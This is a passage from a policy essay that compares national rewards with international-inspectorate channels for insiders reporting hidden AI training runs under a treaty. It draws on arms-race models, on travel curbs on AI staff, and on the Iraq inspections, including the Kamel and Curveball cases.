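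Sending every report to the inspectorate would help more, because the inspectorate could tell the parties how many reports each government had sent without naming any informants. A government that advertised heavily for two years and passed on nothing would look as if it was keeping its informants for itself, though it might have had none. A government could also pass on the evidence of a violation and keep the code that came with it.

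Rules on unrelated secrets have the same weakness as the American limit on commercial spying, because the government that writes them also decides whether it has followed them. An outside audit could fix this if inspectors could read the reward office's files and interview its staff. But the inspectors would then learn who the informants were, which might deter an engineer who chose a rival government because it would not share what it was told. An office audited this way would also be close to the inspectorate's own reporting office, except that one country would fund it.

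Reciprocity is the most convincing of the five features because a rival can check most of it and it requires the offering government to give something up. Congress would have to change the law so that the engineer in California could report a violation to Beijing without prosecution, and China would do the same for its engineers. *Article X* moves toward this by protecting reports to any country that has joined the treaty. Each side could read the other's law and see whether prosecutors respected it. A government that secretly used its reward to collect model weights would also have to expect its rival to do the same.

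Chinese AI companies work under closer surveillance than American ones, so Chinese engineers would probably find it harder to respond safely to a lawful offer. American negotiators would have to accept that China might learn more from the arrangement than the United States did. If the United States was complying, China would mostly learn that there was nothing to report, but the FBI would still worry about a steady flow of American engineers talking to Chinese officials.

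### Would a neutral offer fare better?

Defenders of national rewards can reasonably reply that a government that objects to all outside reporting will call any offer espionage, whether the money comes from Washington or an international body. If so, a rival government loses nothing by making its own offer, and the features in the table are wasted effort.

China's Counter-Espionage Law, which the Ministry of Commerce cited in September 2026, covers any foreign organization that buys state secrets or intelligence, not only spy agencies. A 2023 revision extended this to other documents and data related to national security and interests. An international inspectorate that paid an engineer for evidence of a hidden training run would therefore appear to be covered. American law has no exemption for reports to an inspectorate either, so neither a national government nor an inspectorate starts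 with a legal advantage when it offers a reward.

China could make reports to the inspectorate legal by amending its law when it joined the treaty. It would be permitting reports to a body that it had helped to create, whose questions it had approved and whose staff it could complain about. Legalizing a US offer would be harder, because China would have to permit reports to the government that runs the CIA. Beijing could still call an engineer who reported to the inspectorate a spy, but other governments could see that its own law allowed the report. Most of them would see an engineer who answered a US advertisement as an ordinary spy.

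The counterargument is much stronger for countries that never join the treaty. Their laws would treat both offers as illegal, and an inspectorate could not claim their consent. A government trying to reach insiders there would lose little by advertising under its own name, as long as it did not expect a country that had signed to accept the same advertisement.

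## Whether national offers would feed an arms race

A government that regards a reward offer as spying may make a diplomatic protest and also change how it runs its AI program. Critics of national rewards expect such a government to become more secretive, which would worry the government that made the offer and push both sides to race faster. Defenders expect the offer to discourage cheating and reassure each side that the other is not racing in secret.

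### How one advertisement could alarm or reassure

The critics' prediction has five steps:

1. Washington advertises a reward for evidence that a Chinese laboratory has broken the treaty.
2. Chinese security officials can't tell who might answer, so they restrict travel and foreign contacts for all senior AI staff and let fewer people know about each project.
3. Beijing advertises a reward of its own to American AI staff, and American officials take similar precautions.
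4. Both governments lose information they used to get without spying, from conferences, published papers and people who had worked in both countries.
5. Each side knows less, suspects the other of hiding something, and speeds up its own work.

The defenders start from the same advertisement:

1. The reward makes it likelier that someone will report a hidden project, and report it early.
2. Officials who are tempted to cheat expect to gain less before the other side finds out.
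3. Fewer of them cheat.
4. As months pass without a credible report, Washington becomes more confident that China is complying.
5. Washington has less reason to start a secret project of its own as insurance.

The absence of reports reassures Washington only if a hidden project would probably have led to one, and China's precautions make that less likely. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is hiding a project. In the earlier invented example, a large reward gave a 78% chance of at least one report from a 300-person project, so silence should lower the officials' suspicion from 20% to about 5%. If China responded to the offer by cutting the project to 50 people, the chance of a report would be 22%, and silence would lower their suspicion only to about 16%. China's project would still be slower, but the officials would be almost exactly as suspicious as they would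 have been with no reward and a 300-person project.

### What detection does to a race

Economic theory gives the defenders some support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate between these extremes. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

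In one version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe pace builds up a lead of

L × (1 − g)

where L is the delay and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, a six-month delay gives the cheat a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and a one-month delay gives it about two weeks. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't close the gap.

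How much a shorter delay helps depends on the danger. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however quickly they can detect each other, and if it is high, they can sustain restraint however slow detection is. In between, the delay can matter a lot. Suppose safety research moves at half speed, the firms discount the future at 40% a year, and full-speed work raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60% a year and cuts its rival's at 30%. If technology beyond the safe level carries a constant disaster rate of 0.20 a year, restraint can hold with a delay of up to about 18 months. At a rate of 0.16, the delay can't exceed about three months. These inputs are invented, but the example suggests that a report from the engineer within weeks could be decisive in some races and irrelevant in others.

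Early detection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to race will both race however short the delay in detection. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to the United States and China. They suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each laboratory with the company's consent. A paid informant could also shorten the delay, but would work without that consent, which might affect how far the rivals trust each other.

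*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can each stop developing only once, permanently, and can't be sure whether the other is rational or will never stop. If each firm thinks the other is very likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can destroy an outcome in which both stop early, because a firm that can quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first. Only a larger improvement restores that outcome. A national offer could both speed up detection and reduce trust, but nobody has measured either effect.

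Accurate information can be alarming too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. In a related experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind led them to take more risks. Officials who learned from the engineer that China was six months ahead might likewise cut back their own safety testing, though unlike the players, they have advisers and a treaty to fall back on.

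A US offer that sought training code as well as evidence of violations would look like part of a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a state that races can convince its opponent that racing is necessary, so the fear of a race can cause one.

### Why arms control is rare

Rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits would save them money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect. But the rival may then see other things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of monitoring reveals enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored.

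Their condition for deterring a cheat is, leaving out the discounting of future benefits,

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement that the rival can withdraw, G is the cheat's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

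Suppose that λ is 10%, S is $10 billion, G is $60 billion and k is $1 billion. The temptation is then $5 billion, and the rival needs at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt. The 44% figure applies if success immediately becomes public, as it would if a country tested a bomb. A forbidden AI model could stay hidden, in which case the rival would need a 50% chance. If American intelligence had a 30% chance of detecting a hidden Chinese project, the two countries could not make a deal that relied on that intelligence. A reward that raised the chance to 50% would make a deal possible without inspectors entering China.

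Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on each side's own intelligence a closed deal. Their best example is the Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars, which limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any being built. Countries monitored each other through spies and newspapers, and the treaties held down spending on big ships until the mid-1930s, when Japan and Germany abandoned them. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once each side could count the other's silos by satellite.

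These cases show that spying can steady an agreement, which supports the case for national rewards. They are weaker evidence for advertising those rewards publicly, since none of the cases depended on an advertisement. They also involved large objects. An undeclared data center resembles a battleship, because hundreds of people build it over many months. The engineer's hidden training job is closer to military aircraft, which the same interwar governments failed to limit because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers and outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

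An open deal, in which the monitored state cooperates, also has to meet the security condition. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces in the early 1930s because they would have shown how few weapons it had, and it feared that France would then stop believing its promise of protection against Germany. Britain was not hiding any cheating, so its refusal shows that a complying state can have as much to hide as a violator.

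Negotiators sometimes find ways to check compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept the same treatment. By 1987 the two sides had agreed on narrower inspections for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials had devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. An inspectorate that takes an insider's report and tells the parties only whether a violation occurred would similarly limit what they learn.

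Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes mostly from records of what officials said, so it shows convincingly that officials worried about exposing secrets. It is harder to show that this worry made the talks fail, since some governments may have wanted the weapons anyway. Still, the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, which is closer to the situation in AI.

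### When a leak costs more than the treaty is worth

Now suppose the engineer is honest but mistaken. The treaty exempts the job missing from the declaration, so China has done nothing wrong. The engineer reports it and, in answering questions, explains the training method. The rival in the left-hand column of the table keeps every technical detail. The inspectorate in the right-hand column checks the report, tells the parties that there was no violation, and keeps the rest confidential. All the figures are invented.

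| | Report goes to a rival | Report goes to the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the treaty to China, per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost to China if the rival learns the method | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Chance that the rival learns it | 100% | 10% |
| Expected cost per report | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| What remains of the treaty's value after one report a year | $6 billion | $9.6 billion |
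| After three reports a year | −$2 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Reports a year that would cancel the treaty's value | 2.5 | 25 |

With three such reports a year, the leaks cost China more than the treaty is worth to it, even though it has never cheated. The 10% in the right-hand column allows for a spy inside the inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral monitor removes the conflict between openness and security in principle, but only if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep what it learns secret. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN teams that inspected Iraq. If a rival had a 70% chance of learning whatever the inspectorate learned, each report to the inspectorate would cost China $2.8 billion, and four reports a year would cancel the treaty's value.

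The table is unfair to national rewards in one way, because a rival would keep spying even if China left the treaty. China should count only the leaks that the treaty adds. If one of the three leaks would have reached Washington anyway, the treaty costs China two leaks, or $8 billion, and is still worth having. By this reasoning, a rival's offer to people whose government treats responding as treason does little to make the treaty less attractive, because the rival could make the same offer without a treaty.

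The calculation changes if the treaty makes such reports legal, as *Article X* would. Reports to Washington might then rise from one a year to four. The three extra leaks would cost China $12 billion, leaving it better off outside the treaty. Legalizing reports would do more than any other reform to make a national reward acceptable, but it could also lead China to reject the treaty, unless the paying government collected only evidence of violations. If each report revealed only a site, some dates and a number of chips, and cost China perhaps $100 million, it would take 100 extra reports a year to cancel the treaty's value to China.

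Leaks can also change what the recipient wants. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement fails if monitoring reveals so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit its advantage than comply. American officials who had collected several Chinese training methods might decide that they could win a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in its games and one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. Such games are useful for learning what actions players consider, but they can't show how often governments would take them.

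### Restrictions on AI staff so far

China has visibly begun closing off its AI staff, which is the second step in the critics' argument. But no government has publicly offered AI insiders a reward, so no such offer can have caused this.

Chinese authorities have long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, citing unnamed sources, reported that by May 2026 some AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to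 other private firms*, companies were also asking top researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek.

New Chinese rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow exit bans on citizens who break technology export regulations and endanger the country's industrial or technological security. A political scientist quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warned that the government could define such offenses vaguely. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) said Bloomberg had reported two weeks later that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. The approval requirement was not a total ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

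None of these reports mentions the CIA's appeals as a reason for China's restrictions, although some of the dates are close. The May restrictions came three months after the CIA appealed to people in advanced technology. The family rules came 20 days after the agency's deputy director spoke of Chinese companies as targets, but China had published the September rules in July, before that speech. The reports point to a general fear of losing technology and people to the United States. That fear grew when Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and barred two of the founders from leaving China. However, Bloomberg's sources did not necessarily link the travel restrictions to Manus.

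Most of this would probably have happened without any appeal from the CIA. Competition alone gives a government reasons to hide its work, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy. A reward offer might lead officials to tighten the restrictions or extend them to people they now ignore, such as data-center electricians. If Beijing began to restrict electricians' travel soon after an American offer that mentioned data centers, that would be much better evidence for the critics than anything seen so far.

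American companies have also tightened security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects, moved some of its technology to offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. The company had sped up these changes after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 because it suspected DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation. The changes had no reported link to an offer to staff. The Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but that does not appear to be a response to an offer either.

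The clearest official response to actual offers was the FBI's seizure of the fake consulting firms' websites, which did not restrict anyone's travel. A government can evidently respond to foreign recruitment without isolating its researchers, though the United States has less power than China to confine them.

It is harder to establish whether less contact makes governments more suspicious. A researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects famous researchers and executives to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers move less. The researcher says the "tacit layer", the practical know-how that people carry with them, would then stop moving. China's restrictions fall on famous people first, so both groups may end up moving less. American officials would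 then probably know less about Chinese laboratories, but nobody has shown that they have become more fearful or sped up American work as a result.

The restrictions also weaken a national reward more than one from a treaty body. An engineer without a passport can't easily use an offer of asylum, and a family that needs permission to go on holiday can't quietly leave first. An inspectorate with an office near the data center could still receive the report. But its offer of protection abroad would also be of little use unless the treaty obliged China to let informants and their families leave.

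## What Iraq showed about defectors and neutral inspectors

In November 2002 the Security Council ordered Iraq to let United Nations inspectors interview weapons scientists abroad and bring their families out too. The inspectors never used this power, although Washington pressed them to. The dispute came near the end of twelve years in which national intelligence agencies and neutral inspectors looked for the same Iraqi insiders. Iraq is the best case for comparing a rival state's offer to insiders with an inspectorate's.

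After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had run the IAEA, led it.

Iraq is also unusual because investigators could later check the insiders' claims. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no attempt to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It also found no biological stockpiles or mobile biological laboratories, and no substantial chemical stockpile, according to the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up to explain why American intelligence had been wrong.

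### Hussein Kamel's defection

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programs until he fled to Jordan in August 1995. UNSCOM was already close to exposing the biological program. Earlier that year it had confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than civilian laboratories could use.

Without waiting to hear what Kamel would say, Baghdad dropped an August 31 deadline it had set for UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and invited him to visit, according to the oil newsletter MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995). Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons before the war, handed over a large cache of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Iraq's fear of what Kamel might say produced more information than he later did, which supports the argument that the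 possibility of a report can change a government's behavior.

Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and UNSCOM missile specialist Nikita Smidovich questioned Kamel in Amman on August 22 for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons but had kept blueprints, computer disks and two missile launchers so that it could resume production one day. The Iraq Survey Group later confirmed his main point, concluding that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991.

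The inspectors could test parts of Kamel's account on the spot because they had four years of records. They asked about Iraq's newly disclosed crash program to make a bomb out of reactor fuel. Kamel denied it, although the program had run under him. They also showed him a document they had received by fax in April 1995 and believed was a forgery. He pointed out mistakes in it and agreed that it was forged. When Zifferero connected it with Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left Iraq, Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar". Kamel may have had his own reasons for saying so. Still, inspectors who could check insiders against each other and against an archive were harder to fool than an agency that had only one person's word.

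Intelligence officers probably questioned Kamel too. In Fischer's TIME interview, *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, Kamel denied meeting the CIA, but Fischer's sources said he had.

Nothing suggests that a payment prompted Kamel to leave. He told Fischer that he had acted in his country's interests. *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995) gives less flattering reasons: his influence was shrinking, and the security services had begun to investigate him. The report also says that Jordan's king arranged the escape with the Americans, who hoped Kamel might replace Saddam. That may be wrong, but Baghdad evidently saw the defection as a foreign plot even though Kamel also spoke to the UN.

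Jordan, not UNSCOM, protected Hussein Kamel, and only while he stayed there. According to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003), he went home in early 1996 after pleas from his family and assurances from Baghdad, and Saddam's security services killed him.

Iraq gained little from its new openness. In a 2006 study that the Senate Intelligence Committee later disclosed, the CIA concluded that Iraq had tried to come clean in 1995 and expected the UN to view it more favorably. Instead, the admissions convinced other governments that Iraq had been lying, and inspections became more intrusive. According to Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (2006), Saddam decided that the weapons were a pretext for removing him. American analysts, who had badly underestimated the biological program, judged in 1997 that Iraq was still hiding parts of it. Kamel's evidence that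 the weapons had existed influenced them far more than his statement that they were gone.

The designers of an AI treaty could make the same mistake. If a government admits to a hidden training run after an insider exposes it, and faces harsher inspections with no way to restore its standing, it has little reason to admit to a second.

### Spies among the inspectors

UNSCOM was an international body, but its inspectors remained employees of their own governments, and the UN covered only their travel and daily expenses, Hans Blix told Pomper and Kerr in June 2003 (*Interview with Hans Blix*). In early 1999, shortly after the inspectors had left Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring operation to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports gave Iraqi officials evidence for their longstanding claim that the inspectors were spies.

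The affair was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and the United States and Britain had bombed it in December 1998. But the Security Council never sent UNSCOM back. When it created UNMOVIC, it required the inspectors to be UN employees from a range of countries. Blix took this to mean that the new body should not be "any kind of adjunct to western intelligence". UNMOVIC did not work for governments, though it could take intelligence from them.

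No inspectors worked under the Council's disarmament mandate in Iraq from December 1998 until November 2002. According to PBS (2004), which was reporting on a Senate inquiry, the CIA had no human sources of its own in the country after the inspectors left. An intelligence service that uses an inspectorate as cover risks losing both the inspectorate and much of its own knowledge.

Blix had heard people say that Iraq had spies inside UNSCOM and so sometimes knew where the inspectors were going. An engineer thinking of reporting a hidden training job would fear such spying more than American eavesdropping, because a spy for the engineer's own government could learn the engineer's name.

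The reform helped somewhat. Iraq never refused UNMOVIC access to a site, though it had often refused UNSCOM. Blix thought his inspectors' more respectful manner had helped, but the American threat of invasion is at least as good an explanation. In January 2003, Saddam still accused the inspectors of doing "intelligence work" for hostile governments, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors Try to Fill Gaps in Iraqi Declaration*. Iran has made similar complaints about the IAEA.

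### The argument over taking scientists abroad

Resolution 1441, which the Council passed on November 8, 2002, let the inspectors interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present. Blix agreed that this was needed. A week later he told reporters that defectors had been a very important source of information, and that Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated quite a number of the people earlier inspectors had interviewed. But he doubted that he could take people abroad if their government objected. The Chilcot report, Britain's official inquiry into the war, includes his remarks in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. The same pages describe a British plan to give UNMOVIC a list of ten suspect sites and the ten people Britain most wanted interviewed.

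According to Nadis in *Spiriting away scientists*, the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC in early December to go beyond interviews and aggressively court defections, and some American officials wanted the inspectors to forcibly remove experts who would not leave voluntarily. Blix answered that his team would not "abduct anybody" and was "not serving as a defection agency".

On December 19, Blix told the Security Council that interviews abroad were an option, but that the arrangements needed careful study and he could not take anyone out of Iraq without consent (Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*). Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA, sounded more willing. Dawn reported him saying that his agency would not hesitate to use its power to interview scientists abroad if they had the right knowledge, wanted to go, and had somewhere to live with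 their families.

The inspectors had no homes to offer, so meeting this condition involved national governments again. In 2002 Joseph Biden, then a senator, introduced a bill to offer permanent US residence to Iraqi weapons scientists who provided reliable information, and to their families. A scientist could then have answered a neutral inspector's questions and settled in the United States. But the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, so accepting its offer would have looked a lot like defecting to the enemy.

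A scientist who agreed to travel could not hide it from the Iraqi government and would probably have to leave some relatives behind. An inspector could not easily tell whether a scientist who refused was loyal, was frightened, or had nothing to report.

Iraq and the United States both made the inspectors' work harder. Iraq gave them a list of scientists on December 28, but Blix called it incomplete, and he later said UNMOVIC had more names than Iraq had supplied. ElBaradei said in January that Iraq was not allowing private interviews. Secretary of State Colin Powell admitted that the United States was withholding some intelligence until it knew whether the inspectors could use it. The inspectors left in March 2003 without taking anyone abroad for an interview.

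Since the weapons no longer existed, most honest scientists would have said so, and American officials would probably have blamed their denials on fear for relatives at home. Yet Blix thought interviews were his team's most promising remaining work. Iraq had named people who had helped transport missiles and destroy anthrax and VX, a nerve agent, and their accounts might have made up for the missing records. Blix remained puzzled that officials could list who had moved the material in 1991 but not how much there was.

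These people could have helped Iraq prove that it had complied. A reward for evidence of violations gives them nothing, whether a rival government or an inspectorate pays it. An AI inspectorate could at least interview such people as part of its normal work. A rival's intelligence service would have much less use for an engineer who could only confirm that the declaration was accurate.

The IAEA's most useful nuclear insider was Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a leader of Iraq's atomic energy commission who had not defected. Blix told Pomper and Kerr that the "big revelations" about the nuclear program had come from discussions with Jaffar and from painstaking research by Zifferero's team. This supports the inspectorate's method of repeatedly questioning people who still live in the country, although Iraq had just lost a war when Jaffar began talking.

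### Curveball and the exiles

The case for war relied heavily on an Iraqi who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for political asylum. He told German foreign intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and the Americans knew him as Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that CBS News identified him in 2007 as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

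The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001 but did not try to establish whether he was truthful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Its officers thought their job was to pass the reports on to analysts, who could judge whether a story was technically plausible but not whether he had seen what he described. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, partly because, they said, he spoke no English. The one American who met him before the war, in May 2000, reported that he appeared to have a hangover and spoke English very well.

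Officials eventually found that much of his story was false.

| Curveball's claim | What contradicted it | When the evidence emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Trailers carrying biological equipment drove in and out of a particular site | Satellite pictures showed a wall across their path | 2001 |
| He had developed the mobile plants with colleagues, whom he named | None of the supposed designers knew who he was | 2003, after the invasion |
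| His office began the secret program in 1995, and he worked on it | The office had fired him that year | September 2003 |
| He was present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998 | Travel records confirmed that he was outside Iraq | January 2004 |

American analysts had the evidence about the wall before the war but dismissed it, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. They also took UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq had hidden the plants well. Only people in Iraq could have made the other checks in the table, and the inspectors did not return until November 2002. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, concluded that he had made up his account, and withdrew all of it.

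Other sources had seemed to support his story, including a defector supplied by the Iraqi National Congress (INC), a US-funded exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. In February 2002 the INC's representatives in Washington introduced the DIA to a man named Harith, who said Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories. An officer who questioned him thought some of his information seemed accurate, but that much of it was embellished and someone had coached him, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war*. Harith nevertheless passed a polygraph test (Orton 2019, *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*). A foreign intelligence service had already found him unreliable.

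The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that Harith was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report. Analysts began using the report again in July. It went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, and then into Powell's speech to the Security Council on February 5, 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech without realizing that it included Harith's information.

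The estimate attributed the mobile plants to several sources, which made the claim look far stronger than it was. Suppose officials think such plants are as likely as not, and each independent source is twice as likely to describe them if they exist as if they don't. One source raises the probability to 67%, and four raise it to 94%. But the estimate's four sources were Curveball, Harith and two others who supplied one report each, and one of those two took back his story after the war.

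How much harm the INC did is disputed. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said the committee had concluded that the group tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors (Rockefeller (2006), in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*). The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, rejected the conclusions about the group as "misleading", according to the press report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. The CIA thought the group's sources had made little difference to the overall assessments, and it found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball. Harith's case is more damaging to the INC, though he mattered mainly because he appeared to confirm Curveball.

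The inspectors themselves may have planted the idea of mobile laboratories. In 1998 Scott Ritter, an American on UNSCOM's staff, told the INC's leader, Ahmed Chalabi, that he suspected Iraq of using them, according to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), which summarizes research by Milton Leitenberg. In an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg raised the possibility that the CIA had asked Ritter to look into the subject. If so, a defector might have repeated the CIA's own suspicion back to it. This is speculation, and it fits Harith, whom the INC supplied, better than Curveball. Still, it is a good reason for any reward office to ask open questions, because fabricators could base their claims on an advertisement that describes exactly what a hidden AI cluster would look like.

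### What the offers attracted

Curveball seems to have wanted permanent asylum. In December 2002 a CIA officer noted that he had been more helpful while he needed resettlement than afterward, and the agency later suspected that he had lied to get asylum. Paying only for confirmed reports would not have solved this problem, because an informant in real danger needs asylum before anyone can check the story. Granting asylum based on the danger a person faces, regardless of the value of their information, would weaken the motive to embellish.

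A simple calculation with invented figures suggests why testing insiders' reports matters more than the size of the reward. Suppose a hidden program has a 50% chance of existing. An honest insider may report it if it exists, and a fabricator may report one either way.

| | Small reward | Large reward | Large reward, with checks that catch 90% of fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an honest report, if the program exists | 50% | 70% | 70% |
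| Chance of a false report that passes the checks | 20% | 60% | 6% |
| Probability that the program exists after at least one report | 75% | 59% | 92% |
| Probability that it exists if nobody reports | 33% | 23% | 23% |

A larger reward makes the absence of reports stronger evidence that no one is violating the treaty, but it makes any report less convincing unless the payer can expose most of the liars. Neither a national government nor an international inspectorate automatically has that ability. The DIA belonged to the richest intelligence system in the world and didn't vet Curveball. The inspectors who questioned Kamel had far less money but knew the files. However, governments had satellite pictures that contradicted Curveball, and an inspectorate would have needed governments to share them.

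The most successful national reward in Iraq bought information that was easy to check. In July 2003 an informant told American forces that Saddam's sons, Uday and Qusay, were in a house in Mosul. Troops killed both men, and the US government paid $30 million. The Americans also offered cash for information about unconventional weapons, but there was no hidden stockpile to find. A tip about an undeclared data center would be easy to check, like the Mosul tip, because someone can visit the building. A report of a training job that ended last month is harder to check, like Curveball's claims about trailers, because an inspector who finds nothing unusual has not disproved it.

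UNMOVIC visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, some of them based on defectors' accounts. Blix said it found anything in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. One was a stash of documents. Kamel had told UNSCOM in 1995 that staff had orders to take papers home, so he may have been right about that too. But Blix thought the papers could equally have belonged to a scientist acting alone.

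### Whom other governments believed

In his February 2003 speech, Powell presented Curveball to the Security Council as an eyewitness whose account other sources had confirmed. The United States and Britain still could not get the Council to pass a further resolution authorizing force. RFE/RL (2002) reported that Russia's ambassador had said in December 2002 that his country had heard such allegations many times without seeing evidence, and wanted UNMOVIC and the IAEA to check them. France also wanted verification through the UN, though its ambassador said that Iraq's declaration had not removed the doubts. China's foreign minister thought that assessing Iraq's weapons activities was the inspectors' job.

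Blix concluded that international inspections had "greater credibility than national inspections" and were more acceptable to governments. He was defending his own organization, and France and Russia had political reasons to oppose the war. But later findings support him on one important point. After the invasion, the CIA and DIA announced that two trailers found in Iraq were mobile biological plants, and Curveball recognized some of the parts in photographs. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Blix had said in June 2003 that the Americans had jumped to conclusions about them.

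However, the inspectors never declared Iraq innocent. In December 2002 Blix told the Council that he could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim to have no weapons, and he came close to asserting that some anthrax remained. He repeatedly warned that "not accounted for" did not mean "existing". This caution was honest, but it gave governments that opposed the war little to counter Curveball's vivid details.

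The inspectorate's neutrality also did not sway the United States, the government that mattered most. In March 2003, when an interviewer mentioned the IAEA's view that Iraq had not revived its nuclear program, Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, replied that the agency had missed the program in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Blix disputed this. An AI inspectorate could check an engineer's report, clear China, and still fail to persuade an American president who had already decided that China was cheating.

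### How far the comparison goes

Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. The Security Council imposed inspections on it and, by 2002, had given the inspectors access to presidential palaces and a right to the names of everyone in the weapons programs. The United States and China would be negotiating as equals and would probably never agree to so much. Iraq is therefore weak evidence of whether a powerful state would let an inspectorate talk to its AI staff, but better evidence of what happens to an insider's information after someone receives it.

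The Iraq case is also weak evidence about the effect of rewards. Kamel was driven by fear and ambition, Curveball probably wanted to stay in Germany, and the INC wanted a new government in Baghdad. American funding kept the INC going, but it was not a reward advertised for specific information. The same people might well have acted much the same way if nobody had offered a reward.

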